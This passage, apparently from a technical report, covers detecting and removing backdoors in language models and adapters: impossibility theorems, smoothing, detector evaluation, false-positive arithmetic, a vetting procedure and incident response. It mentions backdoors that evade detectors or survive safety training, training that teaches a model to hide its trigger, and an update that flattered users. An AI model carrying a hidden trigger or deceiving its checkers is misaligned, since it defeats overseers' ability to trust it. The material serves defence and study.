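One could argue that a clean result rules out only careless attackers, because a capable attacker can read the theorems and choose a backdoor that no check will find. Goldwasser and colleagues come close to this view, writing that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

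But the white-box theorems apply only to networks with random layers, obfuscated models, and image classifiers to which someone has added noise. No such theorem covers an attacker who tampers with an ordinary language model and releases it as an ordinary fine-tuned version. Checks can often detect the backdoors that researchers have planted in such models by fine-tuning, adapters or direct edits, as the earlier sections show.

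The theorems also mostly concern a dishonest trainer. They don't help an attacker who alters a published model afterwards, because comparing its hash with the original's would reveal the change. The bank couldn't make this comparison because there was never an honest copy of its model.

A backdoor that is undetectable in the model can still become visible when someone uses it. If the operator has an independent model for the same task, the two models may give different decisions on a loan application that contains the trigger. This disagreement could expose the attack without revealing how it works, although two models without backdoors will sometimes disagree as well.

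The argument is strongest for a customer with only API access, because the black-box theorem covers every classifier and needs the weakest assumption. It has also become stronger over four years, as white-box results have gone from networks with one hidden layer to vision transformers. A backdoor can escape all existing checks even if no one has proved that it will escape future ones.

For the models the theorems cover, no efficient examination of the finished model can certify that an untrusted trainer left no backdoor. Checking still has other uses, but a checker who needs that assurance has to get it from how the model was made, or make any backdoor harmless without finding it.

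### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, including verifying the training itself. A trainer can use cryptographic methods to prove that a computation followed the agreed steps. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant the paper's white-box backdoors. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training they verify. They also suit only customers who know exactly what training they want and need someone else's computers to run it, not those paying for expertise.

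A customer who instead fine-tunes the model may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The customer would probably notice that training had no effect, but would still have the backdoor. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some image classifiers, but not reliably.

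Another approach, called smoothing, averages the model's outputs over many slightly altered versions of each input. Suppose the bank's model wrongly approves a loan of $10,037 but rejects similar amounts. If the bank averages the decisions for all 1,001 whole-dollar amounts from $9,537 to $10,537, the one approval adds only about 0.001 to the average, so the bank rejects the application without needing to know that the backdoor exists.

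The guarantee holds only if the trigger changes the input by much less than the range over which the bank averages. A wider range protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, because it also averages out legitimate differences between applications. The theorem applies to numerical inputs and outputs, and it does not carry over directly to language models because a trigger phrase is not a small numerical change to a sentence.

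*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by a team that again included Goldwasser, starts from an older idea, programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

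For example, to add 7 and 5 modulo 10 with u = 4, the program computes 7 + 4 = 1 and 5 − 4 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, which is the correct answer. The program receives only random-looking questions, never the original one. If n is large, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the chance that fewer than half are correct is about 1%.

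The same trick could keep a backdoor from activating, because the model would never receive the input that contains the trigger. The trick only works for tasks in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to several random ones. Addition has this property, but a request for medical advice can't be split into random requests whose answers combine into the right advice.

Current results reflect this limit. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 work can efficiently correct individual answers if the true function is close to a linear function or a polynomial. It can also produce an entire clean model if the function consists mainly of a few strong periodic patterns. These methods need only query access to the suspect model and do not have to find the backdoor, but they do not extend to general neural networks or language models.

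## Deciding how far to trust a clean result

No published check can prove that an ordinary language model has no backdoor. A clean result can make a backdoor less likely, by an amount that depends on the check's recall and false positive rate. Published figures for both usually come from models that researchers built for the test, so anyone checking a stranger's model has to judge how well those figures apply to it.

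### When the test models change

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three leading backdoor detectors for text classifiers. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger, and the third classifies models using simple statistics of each layer's weights. The researchers first ran all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the backdoored models and 4% of the clean ones. DBS flagged 69% and 17%, and the weight classifier flagged 69% and none.

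They then planted backdoors in models that judged film reviews or detected hate speech, using three kinds of trigger. They trained some of these models in the usual way and others with two less common methods. In the main experiments, the backdoors still worked at least 74% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. Both of the less common methods made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. On Llama 3.2 1B, the weight classifier flagged 77% of the backdoored models after the usual training, but only 17% and 7% after the other two methods.

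Even with the usual training, a detector that scored well on a benchmark did not always work on other models. PICCOLO had the highest recall on the TrojAI sentiment classifiers but detected almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models.

Recall is the only metric Yan and colleagues report for their own models, so their results don't show whether a different threshold would have caught more backdoors without too many false alarms. All the backdoors changed a classifier's verdict, and the Llama result comes from one dataset and one kind of trigger.

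Yan and colleagues advise evaluators to include backdoored models trained in more varied ways when training a classifier and setting a threshold. They also suggest looking for signals that depend less on how the attacker trained the model. For users who can monitor a model after deployment, they think catching a backdoor when someone triggers it may be more reliable than inspecting the model beforehand.

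### Reading a detector's claim

The clean models in a test matter as much as the backdoored ones. If the backdoored adapters were all trained for longer than the clean ones, a detector could get a perfect score just by measuring training length. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoored image adapters, describes a good way to rule this out. For each kind of attack where this was possible, the researchers trained and tested 120 clean adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones but without the backdoor.

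Test backdoors can also be cruder than real ones. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe side effects in the few hundred models they had trained. It was easier to get the models to answer harmful requests, even without the trigger, and their scores on a test of truthfulness moved by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. It was easy to tell that something was odd about these models but hard to recover the trigger. A detector that does well on such models may be reacting to the side effects, so it could miss a backdoor without them. Failure on these models is more informative than success, because a method that misses crude backdoors will probably miss sophisticated ones too.

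Hughes and colleagues argue that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. They point out that every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish. A search for any such rule would therefore produce many false positives.

Haselhorst and colleagues found clues to several backdoors without knowing the attacker's aim, so calling such detection "impossible" seems too strong. A clean result is still easier to interpret if it comes with a list of the behaviours the checker looked for.

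### From 50 clean adapters to a hub of 100,000

The weight screen by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each model family. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms on 50 clean adapters is (1 − f)⁵⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

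The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 5.8%. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and the screen flags every poisoned one. At the highest compatible rate, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapters | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Clean adapters | about 5,810 | about 94,090 | 99,900 |

Only one in 59 flagged adapters would be poisoned. To show that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Even at that rate, the hub would get about 100 false alarms, as many as there are poisoned adapters. The calculation also assumes that the hub's adapters resemble the test adapters, which came from only four datasets.

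By the same formula, a check that catches 50 out of 50 backdoored adapters could have a true recall as low as 94.2%. At that recall, about six of the hub's 100 poisoned adapters would pass, and a clean result would lower the chance that an adapter is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 16,000. At a recall of 17%, as in one of the Llama tests, 83 would pass, and a clean result would be almost worthless because it would lower the chance only to about one in 1,130.

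### Adding a second check

Suppose two checks each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. If they are independent, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If they rely on the same signal, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the table assumes that the second check repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms and 80% of its misses.

| When to flag an adapter | Independent: false alarms | Independent: poisoned found | Same signal: false alarms | Same signal: poisoned found |
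|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 5,810 | 90 | 5,810 | 90 |
| Both checks flag it | 340 | 81 | 4,650 | 88 |
| Either check flags it | 11,280 | 99 | 6,970 | 92 |

A hub with two independent checks could act only on adapters that both flag, which would remove 94% of the false alarms but miss nine more backdoors. A company that vets ten adapters a year might prefer to investigate whenever either check flags one. It would have about one false alarm a year and miss 1% of poisoned adapters. Checks that share a signal help much less under either rule.

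Lelle's weight check and behavioural probes use different evidence, and together they found every backdoored adapter for the small Qwen model. The two checks' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.74, perhaps partly because both rise as a backdoor gets stronger. Lelle had only four clean adapters, too few to show whether the checks tend to raise false alarms on the same ones. The weight check would also add little to the probes on the larger Qwen model.

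Two classifiers that both read weights are more likely to fail together than two checks that use different signals. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, for example, both failed on unfamiliar AdaLoRA adapters. Even checks that use different signals can fail on the same adapters if their thresholds were set using the same narrow set of adapters. Someone using two checks can test for this by running both on new adapters and counting how many of one check's errors the other also makes.

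### What each check has detected

Researchers can also train linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, to separate two kinds of input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which such probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The probes worked even when their training examples did not reveal the trigger, but they may not work as well on other model families.

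In the table below, "none published" means that no study has reported a smallest detectable change for that check. The entries in the third column use different measures, so readers cannot use them to rank the checks.

| Check | Access needed | Smallest change reported as detected | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | Files and a trusted hash | One bit | The trusted version must itself be sound |
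| Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor | Weights, base model and live activations | None published | The traffic that sets the normal range must not resemble the trigger |
| Tracing of knowledge edits | Edited weights | One fact, changed by a rank-1 update | The tracing model needs training on similar edits to the same model |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' screen | Adapter weights | Rank-16 adapter with 1% poisoned training data | Each model family needs its own calibration |
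| Lelle's weight statistic | Adapter weights | Rank-8 adapter | The threshold must suit the base model and rank |
| Lelle's behavioural probes | Adapter and base model | Rank-16 adapter with five poisoned training examples | The probes should resemble the trigger |
| PEFTGuard | Adapter weights | Rank-8 adapter | The training set needs similar attacks and LoRA variants |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Complete model | None published | The model must have memorised its poisoned examples |
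| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | Complete model and a clean relative | None published | Some test prompts must be related to the trigger |
| Output-to-input loops | Text only | Rank-8 adapter with 0.22% of the parameters trained | Tested only with triggers in 80% of the training messages |
| Mahalanobis distance | Live activations and trusted inputs | None published | The trigger must cause unusual activations |
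| Functional attribution | Weights and trusted inputs | None published | Language-model tests used one conspicuous fixed reply |
| Linear probes | Activations | None published | Tested on models built for research |
| Log-probability tracking | API with log probabilities | One step of full fine-tuning | The change must affect replies to the test prompt |
| B3IT | API with a temperature setting | One step of full fine-tuning | The model needs prompts with nearly tied answers |
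| Model equality testing | Text only | 42 steps of fine-tuning | The change must affect replies to the test prompts |

A check that finds one small change may miss others of the same size. Lelle's behavioural probes, for example, did much worse on an unrelated trigger phrase.

### Checking a downloaded adapter

A sensible order starts with checks that are cheap and don't run the adapter.

1. **Verify the files.** Compare the base model's hash with the official one, check who signed the adapter, and reject file types that can run code. A match shows that the files are the ones the publisher released. After a mismatch, quarantine the files and get a new copy from the official source.
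2. **Choose a suitable screen.** Find one calibrated for the adapter's base model, rank, LoRA variant and affected layers. If there is none, record the adapter as unscreened and go to step 4.
3. **Screen the weights.** A pass shows only that the adapter does not resemble the backdoored adapters used for calibration. A flag is a reason to quarantine it and gather other evidence, since most flagged adapters may be clean.
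4. **Test its behaviour in isolation.** Run the adapter where it can't reach real data or tools, using ordinary tasks and a varied set of probe phrases. A pass covers only those inputs and the harmful behaviours the checker looked for. A phrase that reliably causes one of these behaviours is strong evidence of a serious fault, though not proof of intent.
5. **Search for a trigger if the stakes justify it.** Microsoft's scanner suits memorised phrases, and activation matching suits topics. The verified base model can serve as the clean relative. A pass makes the kinds of trigger that the method can find less likely.
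6. **Monitor the adapter in use.** The verified base model also makes Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor possible. Quiet traffic doesn't show that the adapter is clean, because the attacker may not have sent the trigger yet.

If a company needs an adapter only for a narrow task and has suitable data, it may be cheaper to train one than to complete all six steps. Training its own removes the risk from the adapter's supplier but not the risk of poisoned data or a backdoor in the base model.

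### Checking a hosted model

The service's operator can check the hashes of the model's files each time the model loads, then monitor its activations. A customer should choose a dated version, if one exists, and compare its replies with those from an independent source before recording a baseline. If the replies match, an obvious substitution is unlikely, but a slight edit is still possible.

The next step is regular monitoring, with log-probability tracking if the API allows it and B3IT if not. As long as there is no alarm, the customer can conclude that the replies to the test prompts have not changed by more than the test can detect. The model could still contain a backdoor that predates the baseline or leaves ordinary replies unchanged, so customers also need to test the model on the tasks where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

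Frequent tests need a strict threshold. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a false positive rate of 5% would produce about 438 false alarms. Repeating the test with new requests after each alarm would reduce that number to about 22, if chance errors in the two tests are independent. Repeating the test won't remove alarms caused by a lasting but harmless change, such as new hardware.

### After an alarm

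The first step is to limit the damage while keeping the evidence. For an adapter, this means saving its hash, the inputs that triggered the alarm and the replies, then taking the adapter out of service without deleting it. For a hosted model, the operator can return to the last trusted version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluations found that an update flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. A customer who can't choose an older version can switch to another provider or suspend the most sensitive uses.

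Published weights are harder to withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than three million times a month. A hub can remove a malicious file but not the copies already downloaded, so it also needs to warn the people who have them. The paper also notes that open models often pass through many hands, which makes it harder to work out who introduced a fault.

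An investigation should start with innocent explanations, such as an announced update, a different rank or an unusual but harmless task. A second check that uses different evidence can then confirm or weaken the suspicion. Failing to find a trigger does not clear the model. Hughes and colleagues compared three methods, and the best recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while the other two never did.

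Even if investigators find the trigger, repairing the model is difficult. Antoun and colleagues could suppress Gaperon's change of language by switching off certain features in the activations that pass from layer to layer, but these are not necessarily the features that best detect the trigger. Further training may not help. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

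It is also not enough to test that a repair has stopped the known trigger from working, because the model may now give useless answers instead. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in which switching off internal components harmed normal performance before it did much to suppress the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing the vulnerability is still an unsolved problem, since some of it may remain after a repair. If an alarm is justified, it is therefore safer to return to a trusted version or to retrain from a verified base model with inspected data. The new model then has to go through the same checks, including tests with the old trigger in case the poisoned examples are still in the data.
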